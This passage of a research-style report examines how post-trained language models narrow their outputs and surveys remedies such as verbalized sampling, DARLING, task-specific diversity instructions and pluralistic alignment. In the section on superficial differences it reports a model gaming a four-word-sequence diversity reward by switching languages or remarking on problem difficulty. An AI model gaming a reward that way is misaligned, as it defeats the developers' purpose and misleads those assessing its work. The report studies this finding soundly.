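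Wright and colleagues' measure could also show whether the web itself is becoming less varied, but they ran their Google searches only once, on January 1, 2026. Repeating the searches every year matters as much as testing new models, because if search results become less varied, a model could match the variety of Google's results without giving anyone a wider range of information.

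## Methods that make a model's answers more varied

Users and developers can try to counter narrowing without waiting for long-term studies. Post-training makes a model's rarer answers less likely but doesn't erase them, so a different kind of request can recover some of them. Developers can also change the training or spread an application's users across several models.

| Method | Who has to act | What it costs |
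|---|---|---|
| Ask for several answers with their probabilities, then draw one (verbalized sampling) | The user, or an application that rewords requests in the background | Several times as much text for each answer used |
| Reward a model during training for good answers that differ in meaning (DARLING) | The developer, or anyone who can train an open model | A round of training, plus a second model that compares answers |
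| Use several companies' models | The application, or a user with several accounts | More subscriptions or contracts, and sometimes more answers to read |

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, also proposed a remedy that requires no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. The method relies on these two requests having different typical responses. A model asked to "tell me a joke about coffee" typically gives one particular joke, but if asked for five with their probabilities, it typically gives a range of jokes similar to that in the text it first learned from.

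Single requests for the name of a US state mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked instead for a probability distribution over the states, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the same gap in survey answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 American survey questions in the role of 100 different people and compared its answers with the real survey results. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the error was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead asked the model what share of people would give each answer.

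The random draw should take place outside the model, because a die or a few lines of ordinary software will do it better. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

A user could send this request, adapted from the one that Zhang and colleagues published:

> Describe an ordinary morning in a small harbour town in 2050, in one sentence. Give five possible answers, each with its probability. Sample at random from the full distribution.

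The answers below are invented.

| | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents water the rooftop gardens before the solar ferry leaves. | 0.45 |
| 2 | Volunteers check the flood gates before the school opens. | 0.25 |
| 3 | Half the houses on the quay stand empty, and the last café opens at ten. | 0.15 |
| 4 | A queue forms outside the town hall for the day's ration of fresh water. | 0.10 |
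| 5 | Nobody leaves for work, because the automated port pays everyone's rent. | 0.05 |

Suppose every resident received this list and drew one answer according to the probabilities. Two residents would then get the same answer 30% of the time (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If they ignored the probabilities and chose among the five answers with equal chance, they would match 20% of the time. If each resident instead asked the model for a single answer, and it gave the gardens 95% of the time, they would match at least 90% of the time.

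A user can also request only answers with a probability below 0.10, which would exclude the gardens and the flood gates. Zhang and colleagues found in their tests that lower limits produced more varied answers.

### How well verbalized sampling works

Zhang and colleagues measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in poems, stories and jokes with verbalized sampling as with single requests. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", three single requests all produced stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

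People also noticed the difference. In the table, 1 means that raters found pairs of texts very similar, and 4 means very dissimilar.

| | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain came from asking for a list in the case of jokes, and from adding the probabilities in the case of stories. Terwiesch and colleagues had also found that asking for a list helped with product ideas. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones when asked to list them all and 87% when asked for probabilities too. A small Llama model covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. Someone who finds the probabilities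 awkward can therefore get part of the benefit by asking for five different answers and picking one at random.

Diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in their smaller versions. The basic method somewhat lowered writing quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, especially in the smaller models. Two variants, one of which had the model reason step by step first, raised quality in the larger models. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gains may be different today.

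The model may invent the probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues checked them only for closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages, where researchers can count how often each name appears in a body of text. Nobody can do this for mornings in 2050. Even an accurate figure would describe how common an answer is in text, not how likely the future is. A resident who sees "0.15" beside the empty houses may still read it as a forecast, and the box experiment showed that people change their behaviour because of a supposed prediction. An application can avoid this by hiding the numbers and drawing each answer with equal probability.

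An equal draw also picks strange answers more often, and some answers are rare because they are bad. Asking for more unusual answers doesn't guarantee variety. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o increasingly eccentric personas and constraints, its product ideas moved further from the students' ideas but did not steadily become more different from one another.

### DARLING

Verbalized sampling requires changing the request. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a method that instead trains the model to give more varied answers to ordinary requests. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

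DARLING adds a second model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. It learned this from pairs that people had labelled, and it sorts the answers to each request into groups with the same meaning. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group. The reward is then:

reward = quality × difference

Suppose a model writes four descriptions of a town in 2050, and three of them describe much the same green harbour. The quality scores in this example are invented.

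| Answer | Quality | Quality minus average | Difference | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar ferries pass the rooftop gardens. | 0.90 | +0.12 | 1/3 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Every roof has a garden, and the boats run on sunlight. | 0.84 | +0.06 | 1/3 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| The harbour is green and runs on solar power. | 0.78 | 0.00 | 1/3 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| Half the houses on the quay stand empty. | 0.60 | −0.18 | 3/3 | 0.60 | +0.24 |

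Training on quality alone would make the answer about empty houses rarer, because it has the lowest quality score. With DARLING, it is the only one of the four answers that becomes more likely. As it becomes more common, more of the model's answers will share its meaning and its difference score will fall, so it shouldn't replace the answer about gardens as the default.

Multiplying the two scores partly protects against rewarding nonsense. If the fourth answer had a quality of only 0.10, its reward would also be 0.10, well below the average. But a mediocre answer with a quality of 0.35 would still get a higher reward than the best garden answer.

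Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real requests from WildChat. They then counted the different meanings in a set of answers to the same request, and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with a reference model's.

| | Different meanings, small model | Comparisons won, small model | Different meanings, large model | Comparisons won, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
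| Trained on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Trained with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety in the small model, but added variety in the large one. Quality also rose more than with training on quality alone, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer finds better ones. Both models scored higher on a creative writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

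The mathematical results are stronger evidence, because a program can check whether an answer is right, which is not possible for pictures of 2050. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models and tested them on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Compared with training on quality alone, DARLING raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 3.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The larger gains over many attempts suggest that the models were trying genuinely different methods.

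### Superficial differences

Li and colleagues also tested a measure of difference that takes less computation. It rewarded answers for containing four-word sequences that the other answers lacked. On mathematics problems, the model learned to earn this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. It solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt than a model trained on quality alone.

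Comparing meanings reduces this problem, but someone must still decide which meanings count as different. If the second model overlooked who owns the homes in a town, as embeddings can, DARLING would do nothing to preserve both council and company ownership. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only in a context, and that the people affected should specify which differences matter. Sourati and colleagues add in their review that it is unclear whether variety from such methods is rooted in culture and experience, as human variety is, or is superficial.

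One of DARLING's examples shows another side effect. A user asked for the name of one shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no explanation. The original Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but added a long justification every time.

### Other training methods

Several other methods try to preserve variety in creative writing. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that gives unusual answers more weight in training and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. A third, DivPO, trains a model to prefer answers that are good but rare. When Li and colleagues tried DivPO on the small Llama model, it preserved 4.34 different meanings but won only 43.5% of the comparisons, fewer than training on quality alone did.

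*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert markers that open a freer passage, closer to what it would have written before post-training. People rated the resulting stories more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. The stories were also at least as varied as those from a combination of several models, although the method runs only one.

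*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses markers differently, training a model to produce different kinds of answer depending on the marker it receives. An application could give each resident a different marker so that answers vary across a town. With DARLING alone, two residents might still get the same future. Two companies that both used DARLING could also end up with models that give the same five futures, because the reward compares each answer only with the same model's other answers.

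### Several models and what people do with them

People may not use the variety in more varied output. If all the residents of the harbour town read the five invented answers and 80% chose the gardens, two residents picked at random would have made the same choice at least 64% of the time. This could easily happen if users share the raters' preference for familiar text. Drawing an answer at random avoids the problem but takes the choice away from users.

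People may be more open to unusual answers than this suggests. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), 16 regular users of AI for creative tasks compared ordinary answers with versions the researchers had made more divergent. Only one chose the ordinary version. But the study is small, and a group's answers don't become more varied if everyone chooses the same unusual one.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) tested many ways of dividing the work between people and models. The tasks were to explain a strange event, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one, and to write a very short story containing three given words. Some participants worked with a single Qwen model, and others with a mixture of five open models, including Qwen, combined with a range of personas. The researchers collected 4,400 texts,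 including some written by people alone and some by AI alone.

To predict collective diversity, Nguyen and colleagues treat the texts as a blend of human and AI writing. Let p be the AI's share of the blend, which is the proportion of people who use AI multiplied by its influence on their texts. If half the people use it and its influence is 0.4, p is 0.2. The expected difference between two randomly chosen texts is then:

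diversity = (1 − p)² × D_people + p² × D_AI + 2p(1 − p) × D_between

D_people is the average difference between two texts written by people, D_AI is the average difference between two texts written by AI, and D_between is the average difference between a text by a person and a text by AI. In the table, which uses invented values, D_people is 0.80, D_between is 0.85, and D_AI is 0.30 for a narrow model and 0.75 for a varied one.

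| AI's share (p) | Diversity with the narrow model | Diversity with the varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Making a model more varied has little effect when people use little of its output, but a large effect when they use nearly all of it. A moderate share of AI text can add variety because it differs from what people write. In several of the measured cases, the mixture of human and AI text was most varied when only some people used AI.

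Nguyen and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to their data and predicted the results of arrangements they had left out. The average error was 0.031 when they used only the proportion of people with AI. It fell to 0.022 when they added how varied the AI's texts were and how far they were from people's, and to 0.016 when they also added the AI's influence. Both the variety of the output and its uptake therefore matter.

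In most arrangements, the mixture produced more varied texts than the single model. The study can't separate the effect of the five models from that of the personas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personas alone can raise a model's diversity to human levels, whereas Dong and Yakura found that their simulated people always fell short of that level.

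Variety also depended on who wrote the final text. When the single model supplied ideas and people did the writing, the explanations were more varied than those of people without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing, both were less varied. This seems to contradict Dong and Yakura's experiment, in which AI's ideas reduced variety. Different measures may partly explain the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of whole texts, which also reflect style, while Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors separately from the explanations.

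People may also change a draft more than a model does. In the experiment that passed stories through six steps, Li and colleagues (not the group that developed DARLING) found that people more often removed or transformed parts of the story, while AI agents tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated different levels of AI use by mixing texts from separate groups, and their participants followed fixed steps. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to ordinary use. It analyses essays by 247 people who wrote without AI, with one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), or with both. The assistants commented on the essay as it developed and answered questions. When people used both, the assistants had different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence.

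Kumar and colleagues used another model to extract the main points of each essay, then measured how similar these points were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two was not (p = 0.065), so the result suggests, but does not establish, that a second assistant protects variety.

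The group with one assistant already included users of both companies' models, and its ideas still converged. Dividing a population between Claude and ChatGPT may therefore not be enough to keep ideas varied. Any benefit of having two assistants may have come from their different roles or from seeing two sets of comments. Both arrangements improved the essays by similar amounts, but people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One said that getting comments from ChatGPT and then from Claude had made them "less sure about my direction".

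## Matching variety to what the user asked for

Someone asked a chatbot for one name for their son and explained that choosing among several made them anxious. A list of ten names would be varied, but it would ignore the request. Yet if every parent who asks the same question gets "Kabir", many boys will end up with the same name. The model can avoid both problems by giving each parent one name and varying that name between parents.

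In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), researchers from Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that whether sameness is a problem depends on the task. Methods that add variety everywhere can therefore do harm, for example by changing the facts in a history answer to make it different from the last one.

### What counts as a different answer

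Jain and colleagues treat two answers as different if a user who had read one would not find the other redundant. They divide requests into eight types and define what counts as different for each type.

| Type of task | Example | What makes two answers different |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing should; the answers should agree |
| Many right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country |
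| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Problem or design with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or the method |
| Facts about the world | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, setting, genre, tone or point of view |
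| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view behind the advice |

One way to count the divisors of 196 is to divide by 2 until you reach 49, which is 7². Another is to start from 14 × 14 and factor each 14. Both give 2² × 7², so 196 has (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9 divisors. A student may learn something from seeing both methods, but an answer of 10 would be wrong.

To check these definitions, Jain and colleagues had 22 professional data labellers judge 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half of the labellers saw the definition for each task, and the others decided for themselves whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Models that applied the definitions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the unguided labellers, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and 0.65 for a measure of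 shared words.

The labellers agreed least about creative writing, where only about three-quarters of their labels matched. People can disagree about whether two stories are really different, and probably also about whether two pictures of a town are.

### Telling a model how its answers should differ

In this method, the model first classifies a request as one of the eight types, then receives an instruction written for that type. For a mathematics problem, the instruction is to give solutions that use different strategies. For a story, it is to vary elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. For a question with one right answer, the wording can change slightly but the answer must stay the same.

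Jain and colleagues tried this on 344 requests with five models, collecting five answers to each request. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with an instruction to give different responses that didn't explain what "different" meant. The table shows how many, on average, of Claude 4 Sonnet's five answers were meaningfully different. For the last two columns of counts, the model wrote all five answers in one reply. Three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet itself, graded quality from 1 to 5 using a checklist for each request, and the table gives their average scores.

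| Type of task | Ordinary answers | Told to differ | Told how to differ | Quality, ordinary | Quality, told how to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 3.09 | 3.26 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 4.33 | 4.17 |
| Problem or design with many solutions | 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.86 | 4.76 | 4.03 |
| Facts about the world | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 4.45 | 3.79 |
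| Creative writing | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 | 4.73 | 4.60 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.85 | 4.24 |

For advice, most of the gain came from simply asking for different answers. For creative writing, explaining what kind of difference to aim for added more than one extra story in five. The method also worked on the request for a metaphor about time, which models usually answer with a river. On a map of the answers' embeddings, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers covered 3.5 times as much area as before, and GPT-4o's covered 1.7 times as much.

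Jain and colleagues describe the loss in quality as negligible. That seems fair for creative writing, but less so for advice, where Claude's score fell by 0.6 points, or for open-ended problems, where GPT-4o's score fell from 4.66 to 3.66. The researchers capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, so five answers in one reply had about 200 tokens each. When GPT-4o instead wrote its solutions one after another, each in its own reply, it scored 4.26, so length probably explains only part of the loss.

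Later answers can also be worse because the model has already given the good ones. When asked how to tighten a loose door knob without the right screwdriver, GPT-4o first suggested gripping the screws with pliers. Its other answer was to wrap a rubber band around the base, with the caveat that this doesn't tighten the screws.

Even on questions with one right answer, agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are correct. GPT-4o averaged 2.11 different answers across five ordinary attempts, and one when instructed to keep the answer the same. But the quality of its answers did not improve, and most of the questions were obscure factual ones chosen to defeat strong models. A model that writes five answers in one reply can repeat its first guess. When separate attempts disagree, the user at least has a warning that the model is guessing.

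The method also depends on sorting requests correctly, because a model that mistakes a factual question for a creative one will vary the wrong thing. The three large commercial models chose the same type as the researchers in 82 to 86% of cases, but the two small open models did so in only 46 to 56%.

Developers could build the same distinction into training. In a preliminary experiment, Jain and colleagues adapted DARLING's reward. For questions with one right answer, they multiplied quality by 1 minus the difference score, so that agreement between answers raised the reward. For other requests, they replaced DARLING's general test of difference with their task-specific one, which increased meaningful variety further.

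### Three requests about a town in 2050

Jain and colleagues tested only text, but their approach extends naturally to pictures and scenarios. The table applies it to three requests about the future of the same town.

| Request | What is fixed | What is open | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draw my town in 2050" | One picture, this town, the year | Who lives there, what they live on, who owns the buildings, how high the sea is | Ask which town, if it doesn't know; otherwise draw one picture and state the main assumptions |
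| "Draw my town in 2050 with trams and no cars" | The same, plus trams and the absence of cars | The same, apart from transport | Simply comply |
| "Give our council four futures to debate" | Four futures, and their purpose | How the four differ, how far ahead they look | Offer real alternatives, and ask which decision they are for |

In the first request, the name of the town is the only missing detail that the model can't reasonably guess. Questions about the sea level, the population and the housing market would ask too much of a user who is only briefly curious. The model would do better to draw something and add a line such as "I assumed that the sea wall holds and that the population stays the same. I can also draw the town without the wall." The user then knows which details the model supplied and can change them or ignore the remark.

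If thousands of residents send this request, the pictures should also differ between residents. An application could do this with verbalized sampling, drawing one description at random before it makes the picture. The descriptions should differ in things like jobs, residents and the sea, not just the weather.

The second user asked for no cars, so a car in the background would be a mistake, however original the picture. The model has to decide whether "no cars" also excludes buses and ambulances, but it should guess rather than ask, because a wrong guess is easy to correct. It should also avoid using the picture to argue for or against banning cars. Boarded-up shops beside the tram line would suggest that the ban had ruined the town, while crowds of smiling shoppers would suggest that it had helped. Given what models draw by default, they are more likely to add the smiling shoppers. Either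 detail is acceptable, since the user didn't say how the shops should look, but neither should appear every time.

In the third request, variety is the whole point. Four green harbours with different boats would meet the number and fail the purpose. Dator's four types of future offer one way to make the differences substantial:

- The port expands, and the council spends the income on a higher sea wall, but few of the people who grew up in the town can afford to live there.
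- The port closes, half the houses stand empty, and those who remain have plenty of space and no money for the wall.
- Residents agree to ration water and building land and move everyone off the quay together, including families who wanted to stay.
- Automated ships and factories pay everyone an income, and hardly anybody in the town understands how they work.

Each future has arguments for and against it. Presenting both takes some care, because a model's answer may settle the debate in advance, as ChatGPT's did with waste management in Borås. The introduction should also say that these futures are possibilities, not predictions.

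Asking the user which decision they face is more worthwhile here than in the first request. If the council is about to vote on a tram line, four futures that all depend on that line won't help it decide, and a question that takes a few seconds could prevent a wasted evening meeting. If nobody is there to answer, the model can state which decision it has assumed.

### Three forms of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment concerns how a model should serve people who hold different values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives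 each answer as often as a chosen population would.

In a hypothetical survey about their town in 2050, 50% of residents imagined a green harbour, 30% a busy port, 15% a half-empty town and 5% a town that had moved inland. The three kinds of model would respond to "draw my town in 2050" as follows.

| Form of pluralism | What one resident gets | What 100 residents get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All four towns | The same four towns each |
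| Steerable | The town from a viewpoint the resident names, such as a fisherman's | Different towns, if they name different viewpoints |
| Distributional | One of the four, at random | About 50 green harbours, 30 ports, 15 half-empty towns and 5 inland towns |

The Overton answer shows each resident a wider range of futures, but everyone gets the same set, much as people in the brainstorming experiment wrote varied lists that overlapped with each other's. This helps a council, whose members need to debate the same options, but a person who wanted one picture gets three extra. Four futures fit more easily in a paragraph of text than in a single picture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton answers, since longer chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives anyway.

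Giving the full range of reasonable answers has become technically easier. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several models trained on particular communities, and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give a range of perspectives by itself. But someone must still decide which answers are reasonable. The protesters of 2022 would easily accept a picture of Iranian schoolgirls in 2040 with their hair uncovered as reasonable, but the government they opposed would not.

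Steerability suits the request for trams because the user has said what to steer towards. The request for a town specifies nothing more, so the model will produce its default output unless it uses what it knows about the user.

Distributional pluralism addresses the problem of everyone getting the same picture. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values differ, a model with uniform output is inevitably biased towards one part of the range. In the invented town, a model that always drew the green harbour would leave out what half the residents imagine. But matching the survey would reproduce any narrowness in the residents' own ideas, and rare ideas would stay rare. A resident would have to ask for 14 pictures to have an even chance of seeing the town that moved inland.

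The choice of population also matters, because some adults who answer a survey today will have died by 2050, and the children who will be running the town by then are unlikely to have taken part.

### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's January announcement of the current version, calls the document a crucial part of training but warns that the model's behaviour won't always match it.

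The constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but it also lists unnecessary questions during simple tasks among the behaviours that make a model annoying. Asking for the name of the town would resolve a genuine ambiguity, but asking about the shops would be unnecessary.

Askell and Carlsmith argue that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". Under the constitution, Claude should represent multiple perspectives on political and social questions that lack a consensus, which is close to Overton pluralism. In May 2026, Anthropic added that it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor".

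However, these passages are about opinions, and a vision of a green harbour is not obviously an opinion. A model could present both sides of every political question and still describe the same future town to every resident.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) wants its assistant to reduce the risk of pursuing the wrong goal by considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. A wrong picture of a harbour in 2050 wastes only a few seconds, so the same rule that justifies asking before deleting files also justifies drawing the harbour without asking.

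An earlier version also instructed the model to state its assumptions, according to the headings listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Another heading, "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", seems to be more about letting users steer the model towards a perspective than about requiring it to present the whole range every time.

OpenAI says it publishes these rules because people need to know how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can object. People can object to a written rule more easily than to a default like rooftop gardens, which nobody chose and which emerged from training.

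### Who decides what should vary

Unrequested variety can be paternalistic. A woman who wants a picture of her town for her father's birthday card doesn't need a flooded version as well, and adding one to broaden her view implies that she hasn't thought about the future for herself. Askell and Carlsmith warn against paternalism and say that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. But a default output also involves choices the user didn't make, and those choices are the same for everybody. The objection is therefore strong against giving her four pictures, but weaker against giving her one that differs from her neighbour's, provided that it still suits a birthday card.

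Alternatives also take time to produce and read. Some people who wrote essays with two assistants felt overwhelmed by the extra comments, even though the task was serious and they had a reason to read them. Most users will probably tolerate no more than a short line about assumptions alongside a picture they will look at for a minute.

Variety can also look like political bias. If one resident gets a town behind a sea wall and another gets a town under water, each may take the picture as a comment on climate policy. Leaving out sea-level rise would not make the pictures neutral, since showing a dry quay also assumes something about 2050. Stating the assumption doesn't remove the politics, but it lets the user see the choice and ask for a different one.

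Somebody also has to choose which differences count. The instruction that Jain and colleagues wrote for creative tasks lists tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. A model could follow it by describing the same green harbour as a comedy, a detective story and a letter home, without changing who owns the houses, who has moved away or who decides what girls wear to school. A useful list for imagined futures would have to include such things, and whoever writes it will influence what people debate.

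The same problem affects the documents that guide models in general. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) points out that particular groups of people write these documents, so the models may reflect those groups' cultures. A town council can partly avoid this by writing its own list, as the managers in Borås helped to do for recycling. An individual who types one line into a chatbot depends on the developer's choices instead.

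Personalization can vary the futures shown across a group without anyone having to choose a list, while still showing each person only the future they already prefer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes it as a form of steerable pluralism, in which the model adapts to the values of one user. Suppose that half the residents of a town like trams, the other half like cars, and a chatbot stores each resident's preference. It draws tram lines for the first group and wide roads for the second.

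The usual measures of collective diversity, which compare one person's picture with another's, would not detect this. If the chatbot instead chose trams or cars at random for every request, about half of all pairs of residents would have different pictures on any given day, as with personalization. But after ten requests, almost every resident would have seen both towns. To tell the two systems apart, researchers would also have to record what each person sees over time.
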